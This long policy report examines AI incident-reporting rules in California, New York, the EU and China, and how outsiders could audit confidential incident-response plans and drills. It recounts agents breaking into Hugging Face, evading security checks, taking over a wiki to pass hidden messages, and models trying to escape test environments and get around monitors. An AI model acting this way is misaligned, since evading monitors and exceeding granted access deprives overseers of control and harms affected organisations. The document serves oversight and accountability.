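Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements apply only to information removed from the document. OpenAI's section on incident response has no marked redactions because the company keeps the details in a separate internal plan that it does not have to publish.

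SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised a yearly drill in its framework and then skipped it, the state could sue. The company also couldn't quietly drop the promise, because it would have to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. This could lead companies to promise less, since a developer whose framework never mentions drills can't violate it by failing to hold one.

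The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Claiming to have held a drill that never happened could therefore be illegal. To prove the claim false, the attorney general would need evidence from inside the company, and the law protects certain employees who provide it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

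Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as one of four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
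- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the last of these can cover a near miss. If a thief copied the weights of a company's most capable model, SB 53 would require a report only if someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. The law's employee protections use a slightly wider definition, which includes thefts that damage property, but that definition does not add to what the company must report.

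A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the law's penalty clause covers only large ones.

The initial report need only include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can't obtain it through a records request, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act. The exemption also covers the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use that large developers must send the office, normally every three months. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten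 public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That is a good reason for secrecy during an incident, but the exemption has no end date. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. Other outsiders will have to rely on the annual summaries, which must be anonymised and must combine information from different incidents. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether the year was safe or whether every near miss fell below the reporting threshold.

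### New York and the risk of federal override

New York's amended law is similar to California's but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Zhang and colleagues report that large developers must "describe in detail" how they test for catastrophic risks and what safeguards they use, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law, she said the 72 hours would start when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. A company that is slow to determine this has more time to report. Hochul also announced a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports.

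A federal law could override both states' rules, but Congress does not appear to have passed one. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that overriding these laws would generally take an act of Congress.

SB 53 also lets developers choose to follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document with standards at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard and then broke it would violate SB 53. But the federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports while its own law remained in force.

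### The EU's reporting deadlines

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not set a number of days for these reports, but the EU's code of practice does, in Commitment 9:

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
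|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the developer must then provide an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and keep records for at least five years. Developers must also watch for incidents in news reports, research and public databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

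The EU's reports go into much more detail than California's. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must cover the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The developer carries out this analysis itself. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises the EU for not requiring an independent investigation.

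The duty to report serious incidents applies whether or not a company signs the code, which is voluntary. A company that does not sign must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta has not signed.

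Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

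### China's rules for public services

China's binding AI rules are mainly about unlawful content. Measures from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI services to remove such content, retrain or adjust their models if necessary, and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this duty is not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

The emergency guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025 are broader. They sort incidents into ten categories and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But companies are not legally required to follow them. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped and want regulators to make safety frameworks compulsory.

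The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China. They exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an incident involving a model being tested internally.

### Whether the rules covered the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tests whether reporting rules work for internal models, because the model mainly responsible was OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

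California's law clearly can apply to such a model, because it defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. It is less clear whether what happened meets the law's definition of an incident. Nobody was reported hurt, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could apply.

That provision arguably applies here. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, but not attacks on its own controls. But evading a check is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. GovAI reports that California officials said the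 incident fell below the mandatory reporting threshold.

In the EU, the break-in looks much more like a reportable incident, because the code specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The dispute is over whether the Act applied to the model.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the EU AI Act probably did not apply to the incident. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. On this reading, the Act does not cover some of the most dangerous tests, since developers usually test a model's most worrying abilities before they release it.

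Others think the Act may apply more broadly. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports uncertainty over how the Act applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. The escape had real-world effects, but the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial better than an accident.

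*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because it stays in-house. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives this view some support. It excludes models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps a company build its commercial products might not qualify for this exclusion. It is harder to argue that a prototype undergoing a hacking test was essential to any product. A recital also can't create a duty that the Act's articles do not contain.

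The strongest argument that OpenAI had to report the incident rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved. It was already available in Europe, as European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* points out, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it whatever the status of the prototype. If the prototype alone had escaped, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

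OpenAI did notify the AI Office, so the regulator learned about the incident despite the dispute, but the dispute still affects what the office can demand. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the investigation as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

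The EU could address the question without waiting for a court. Küsters suggests that the Commission use the code or official guidance to explain how developers should report incidents in pre-release tests. Changing the code would be quicker than amending the Act, but companies could still argue that a voluntary code can't extend the law.

### Reports the public cannot check

Two other OpenAI incidents show how little outsiders can learn about whether a company has reported an incident. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on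 the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the law requires companies to report without undue delay.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. One of the two outlets may be wrong, or they may disagree about what counts as a report. Readers cannot check because the reports are confidential.

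The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report.

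OpenAI may have had no duty to report either incident. The Act defines serious incidents by their harm, and The Next Web notes that nobody had shown measurable harm from the wiki takeover. If a model behaves in ways nobody intended but harms no one, its developer has no obvious deadline for reporting the behaviour. It can still be an early warning of something worse, as the agents' unauthorised messages at OpenAI were in May.

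Reporting deadlines also have no effect until a developer notices an incident and recognises its own part in it, which OpenAI was slow to do in July. Drills that improve detection could therefore help regulators receive reports sooner, although no AI law requires such drills.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

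Under the accord, an auditor could examine a company's preparations before anything goes wrong, which the state laws and the EU's reporting rules do not provide for. The accord also includes Meta, which has not signed the EU's code. But none of the commitments with a deadline is to report incidents or hold drills, and the accord creates no legal duty to do either. The January standards could include rehearsals of companies' plans, but a company that ignored the standards would not be breaking the law.

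Companies still largely decide what, when and how to report after an AI model escapes its limits, as Fischer and Presta observed in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) at the end of November.

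## How outsiders can check a plan that stays confidential

Outsiders can learn whether a confidential response plan works without reading it if a reviewer they trust watches staff use it and reports the result. How far they can rely on the report depends on who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw and who decided what to publish.

| Way of checking | What the reviewer sees | Who chooses the reviewer | Who controls publication | What the public learns |
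|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator grades an exercise, as at US nuclear plants | The scenario, the exercise and the record of past faults | The government | The regulators | Dates, participants and a report on the results |
| Outsiders investigate an incident, as after the Hugging Face attack | The data and staff that the company makes available | The company | The investigators, but the company can redact | Answers to the questions the company agreed to |
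| An auditor examines drills | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the company | Usually the company | Perhaps only that an audit took place |
| The company discloses incidents voluntarily | There is no reviewer | Nobody | The company | The incidents the company selects |
| Developers share information with one another | What the others choose to share | The developers | The developers | Very little |

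### Exercises that regulators grade

US nuclear plants hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least once every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates the plant's staff and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the response outside the plant, according to the NRC's *About Emergency Preparedness*. Anyone can look up the date, type and participants of each exercise in a list linked from the NRC's *Emergency Exercise Schedule*.

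A nuclear plant's operator writes the drill scenario. Under an NRC procedure (2014), inspectors check that the operator submitted it at least 60 days ahead, which leaves time to object if the scenario is too easy. The staff taking part are not supposed to know what is in it.

The current grading procedure, the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), took effect on 1 July and budgets 80 to 85 hours of inspection for each exercise. Inspectors mainly check whether staff classify the emergency correctly, notify the authorities, estimate radiation doses and recommend suitable protection for the public, such as evacuation. The plant must tell the authorities how serious the emergency is within 15 minutes of declaring it. If an out-of-date phone list causes a delay, inspectors treat it as a possible violation. They also watch for controllers who give participants hints, since a hint can hide a fault.

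Inspectors keep their observations secret until the operator has finished its critique and senior managers have reviewed it. They then compare their observations with the critique. If the operator missed a weakness that the inspectors saw, that may itself count as a failure. The exercise therefore tests both the operator's ability to respond and its ability to find its own mistakes.

Inspectors also look for weaknesses that have come up before. Under the procedure, they should examine the whole history of a problem and not conclude too much from one repeat or one success by a "well-drilled team". The NRC may request a remedial exercise if the first exercise didn't show that staff have the necessary skills, for example because they had recently practised the same scenario.

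FEMA releases exercise results on a timetable. According to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, FEMA scheduled a public meeting for 1 May 2026 on its preliminary findings from an exercise in Pennsylvania and Maryland in the last week of April. FEMA's evaluation was due to the NRC within 90 days, and the public report about 120 days after the exercise. FEMA has sometimes published sooner, as with its *Cooper Nuclear Station After Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2018), which appeared 84 days after the exercise.

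A published report can still be bland. The State of New Hampshire (2024) publicised a FEMA report that praised all the participants in a Seabrook plant exercise. They may well have deserved the praise, and the state had an obvious reason to publicise it. But FEMA would have reported on the exercise however it went, so readers at least know that nobody picked it out afterwards as the best of several.

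The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes totals for exercises in which a mock enemy attacks a nuclear plant. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025. The NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and three more did not take place. The details are in a separate, nonpublic document, so an attacker who reads the public report learns that guards sometimes fail, but not where or how.

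The NRC is now loosening this system. In 2026 it approved cutting resources by about 38% for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). After 2028, plant operators will run the attack exercises themselves while the NRC observes. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective.

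Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defends both changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argues that operators know their own plants best, so their scenarios should be more realistic, and that without a verdict both sides can concentrate on learning instead of winning. This is the argument from candour again, and it may be right about how people behave. But the public would lose the only figure that shows how often the guards fail, unless the NRC replaces it. A regulator could avoid this loss by publishing whether staff met each time limit, without giving an overall verdict.

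Much of the nuclear system would suit AI developers, and inspections would take little time. If each exercise took 85 hours to inspect, covering ten developers once every two years would take about 425 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of one inspector's working time. Developers would need more frequent exercises because they change their systems much faster than nuclear plants do, but even four times as many would need only about one full-time inspector.

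It would be harder to find inspectors who understand the systems and to agree on what to grade. Nuclear plants share a scale of emergency levels, but each AI developer writes its own, and OpenAI has not published its levels. Until a common scale exists, a regulator could start by measuring things that don't need one, such as the time from an alert to a decision. The regulator would also need legal power to attend drills, which none of the AI laws on incident reporting currently provides.

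### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what its models had done. Two work for METR and one for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their terms of access in unusual detail. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

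The outside reviewers took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the prototype that did most of the damage or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for whatever they wanted to see.

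Investigators who depend on a company for data need to know whether it has given them everything that matters. At first, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had helped in other ways. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and estimated from the results that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

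Someone reviewing a company's incident response could use the same check. The reviewer would pick 100 alerts at random from the system that pages on-call staff, then look for each one in the company's incident records. If 20 were missing, the records would be a poor guide to how staff respond.

The terms of the investigation excluded OpenAI's own response. The parties agreed on seven questions, of which six were about the models and one, added at OpenAI's request, was about whether the test had contributed to the models' behaviour. The scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it investigated or whether its planned fixes would be enough. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. That period includes the alert of 27 June and the compromise that staff found on 5 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. Even with complete data for the earlier days,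 the investigators would have had no mandate to ask why staff let the test continue.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. To stop it from doing so unnoticed, the agreement let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work and put a statement about redactions at the top of the report. They state that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI made one of the noted redactions, about how the prototype was trained and used, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They did not see OpenAI's own technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

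Apart from the terms, the amount of material also weakened the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text), so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The model made errors that they took some time to notice. It had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to give a rival's model access to confidential transcripts.

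METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. That access would help explain a model's behaviour. To judge how people responded, investigators would also need the alerts, duty rosters, messages between responders and permission to interview whoever decided to carry on.

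OpenAI also brought in external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits them with validating key findings and helping to identify changes to procedures. An adviser can make a company's account more accurate, but readers can judge the adviser's work much better if the adviser publishes its own report, as METR and Redwood did.

### What an auditor could verify about drills

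Six companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If those auditors look at drills, they could check several claims against records that are hard to fake afterwards:

- system logs and paging records show whether a drill took place and how long each step took;
- calendars and messages show whether staff knew about it in advance;
- the history of the planning documents shows whether managers set the pass criteria before the drill or after it;
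- the company's list of repairs shows whether staff fixed each fault and whether a repeat drill tested the fix;
- expense records and staff interviews may reveal drills that went badly and never reached the list.

An auditor who checks only documents can confirm that the company follows its own procedure, but the procedure may still be poor. The auditor would learn more by attending a drill. They could choose the night, add a complication that the planners don't know about, and see whether the staff on duty cope. Even then, the auditor could not promise that a different team would cope with a different emergency.

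Auditors could follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rule of keeping their observations secret until the company has written its own report. Comparing the two lists of faults then gives a rough estimate of how many both sides missed. If the company found C faults, the auditor found A, and B of them appear on both lists, the estimated total, including the missed faults, is C × A / B. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

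Suppose the company found 12 faults and the auditor found 10. If eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. If only four appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 30. In that case they found 18 together, which suggests that about 12 remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the two sides searched independently and that every fault was equally easy to see. Some faults are hard for anyone to spot, so the true number is likely to be higher.

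A company that hires its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict. Paying the auditor is less of a problem in itself. Under federal rules published on eCFR, FEMA charges nuclear operators fees for evaluating their exercises and writing the reports, but an operator that dislikes the result can't choose another agency. AI developers could accept a similar constraint by letting a regulator assign the auditor or by signing a multi-year contract they can't end early. They could also agree in advance that the auditor will publish a short conclusion in its own words, whatever it finds.

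### OpenAI's disclosures and the problem of selection

Developers can also publish their own incidents. After outside researchers exposed its agents' takeover of the German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework within weeks for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

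*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the six incidents OpenAI released on 16 September were the first reports under that framework. OpenAI also set itself disclosure targets, reportedly six and 12 business days. Both would be much shorter than the 38 days between the July alert and the technical report. But the value of such a target depends on when the count starts and who decides which incidents qualify. A company could meet it every time and still leave out incidents it classifies as minor.

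Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki takeover. He would prefer to expand those laws.

Ten days after OpenAI published its six reports, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes occurred in both internal testing and the real world, and included models escaping test environments, creating messageboards and trying to get around monitors. The article, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), relies on unnamed sources.

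The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies that run more tests also record more episodes, and a company that ran no tests would record none. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

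Readers can learn little about tens of thousands of unpublished episodes from six published reports, because they don't know how OpenAI chose the six. It may have published its six worst incidents, the six it understood best or the six most likely to leak. Readers also can't work out what share of OpenAI's episodes the six represent, because the total covers at least two companies.

Choosing reports at random would not solve this. If a company had 20,000 episodes and 200 of them (1%) were serious, six random reports would have only about a 6% chance of including a serious one. A better rule would be to publish every episode above a stated severity and let an outsider check the rest. If the outsider examined 300 random episodes that the company had classified as minor and found no serious ones, the share of serious episodes among all those classified as minor would probably be below 1%. In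 a pool of 20,000, that could still mean almost 200 serious episodes, so the outsider should look first at the categories where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Sharing information and plans between organisations

Competitors run similar systems, so they can sometimes judge a developer's problems better than any regulator can. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

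Under such an agreement, developers can warn each other quickly without informing attackers. If OpenAI had told other developers in June that its agents were using a software service as a message board, those developers could have checked their own services that week. But the agreement does little for outside scrutiny, because the members decide what to share and the public doesn't see it. A slow rollback or a confused chain of command may not count as a vulnerability or a threat, and a company has little reason to admit such problems to its rivals. There seems to be no public record of members sharing drill results.

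Developers publish little about sharing incident reports. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. One developer, apparently OpenAI, answered "yes". Readers can't tell from that answer how many reports it received or whether it changed anything because of them.

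The registry that Mengesha proposes would go further, because organisations would file their planned responses and the triggers for them before an emergency. The proposal includes ways to make companies take their filings seriously. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios, so that no company could choose easy ones. Organisations with good plans might receive lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when one of their own triggers occurred.

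The bond is the most interesting of these ideas because it would punish a company for ignoring its plan, while the other rewards could go to whoever writes the most impressive document. But it would also give companies a reason to set triggers so extreme that they would almost never have to act. The panel would therefore have to judge the triggers as well as the promised actions, and someone would have to establish afterwards whether a trigger had occurred. Graded drills would help, since they would test a filing before a real emergency.

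### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

All of these checks except the regulator's exercise need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI did not have to invite METR and Redwood back for a second and third visit, and without those visits the investigators would have had far fewer transcripts. A reviewer who hopes for another invitation has some reason to be tactful. Nothing in the report by Wijk and colleagues suggests that they held back, and they list the gaps in their evidence at length, but the next reviewer may feel more pressure to be tactful.

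Researchers who test a company's models in good faith but without an invitation risk breaking its rules and losing their accounts, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research.

Reviewers also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR,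 and said that talking to METR was the job.

An employee who is unsure what they may discuss will probably tell a reviewer less. OpenAI and its reviewers could reduce this problem with a written agreement, available to all staff, that specifies which subjects employees may discuss and whom to ask when in doubt. A legal right to speak to an approved reviewer would be stronger, since the company could not withdraw it after an awkward finding.

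### A minimum disclosure

Developers could publish five facts about every drill without revealing the plan. The entries below use the invented rollback drill from earlier, in which staff took two hours to withdraw a faulty update. The number of faults is also invented.

| Item | Example entry | What outsiders would learn | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and type | A Saturday night in March; unannounced live drill on a copy of the service | Whether the company rehearses, how often and how realistically | Almost nothing, once the drill is over |
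| Scenario class | Faulty update | Which kinds of emergency staff have practised | Which kinds they may not have practised |
| Response times | Detection 25 minutes, approval 40, rollback 55 | Where the delay lies, and whether it shrinks in later drills | Roughly how long a similar attack might run |
| Faults found and fixed | Nine found, seven fixed and retested, two open | Whether the company repairs what it finds | That two weaknesses remain, but not what they are |
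| Reviewer | The organisation's name, and who chose it | Whose judgement they are relying on | Which other organisation may hold confidential details |

Developers can safely publish the date of a drill afterwards, but announcing future drills, as nuclear regulators do, would be riskier. An attacker who knew the date could strike then and hope that staff mistook the alarm for part of the drill. Developers should also count every drill they start, including those they cancel, as the NRC does for mock attacks, so that they can't hold five and publish only the best.

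The scenario classes that a company discloses need to be broad. "Theft of model weights" reveals little, while "theft by an engineer with access to the backup servers" points to a weakness the company is worried about. Over several years, an attacker might notice that a company never rehearses theft, but other outsiders would notice too, which should encourage the company to start.

Response times are the most sensitive item. A thief who knows that approval takes 40 minutes on a weekend night can plan around it. For drills about attacks, a company could publish a range, such as "30 to 60 minutes", or wait to publish the figure until it has fixed the cause of the delay. Exact figures are much safer to publish for drills about a faulty update, since no adversary is waiting to use them.

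The count of faults is useful only if readers can follow it from one drill to the next. Two open faults in March are normal, but the same two a year later would be a bad sign. If the company numbered each fault, readers could see how long it stayed open, even without a description of it. The reviewer should confirm the count, because a company could otherwise make its record look better by merging several faults into one or closing them without a repeat test.

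Naming the reviewer creates a small risk, since thieves may find it easier to break into an auditor's computers than a developer's. The reviewer can limit the damage by examining the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and taking none away. Publishing the organisation's name is enough, and naming individual inspectors would mainly help impersonators.

Going by FEMA's timetable, a reasonable deadline would be about 120 days after each drill. A company that held no drills in a year would have to report zero. That might encourage an attacker, but the company could easily change the figure by holding a drill.
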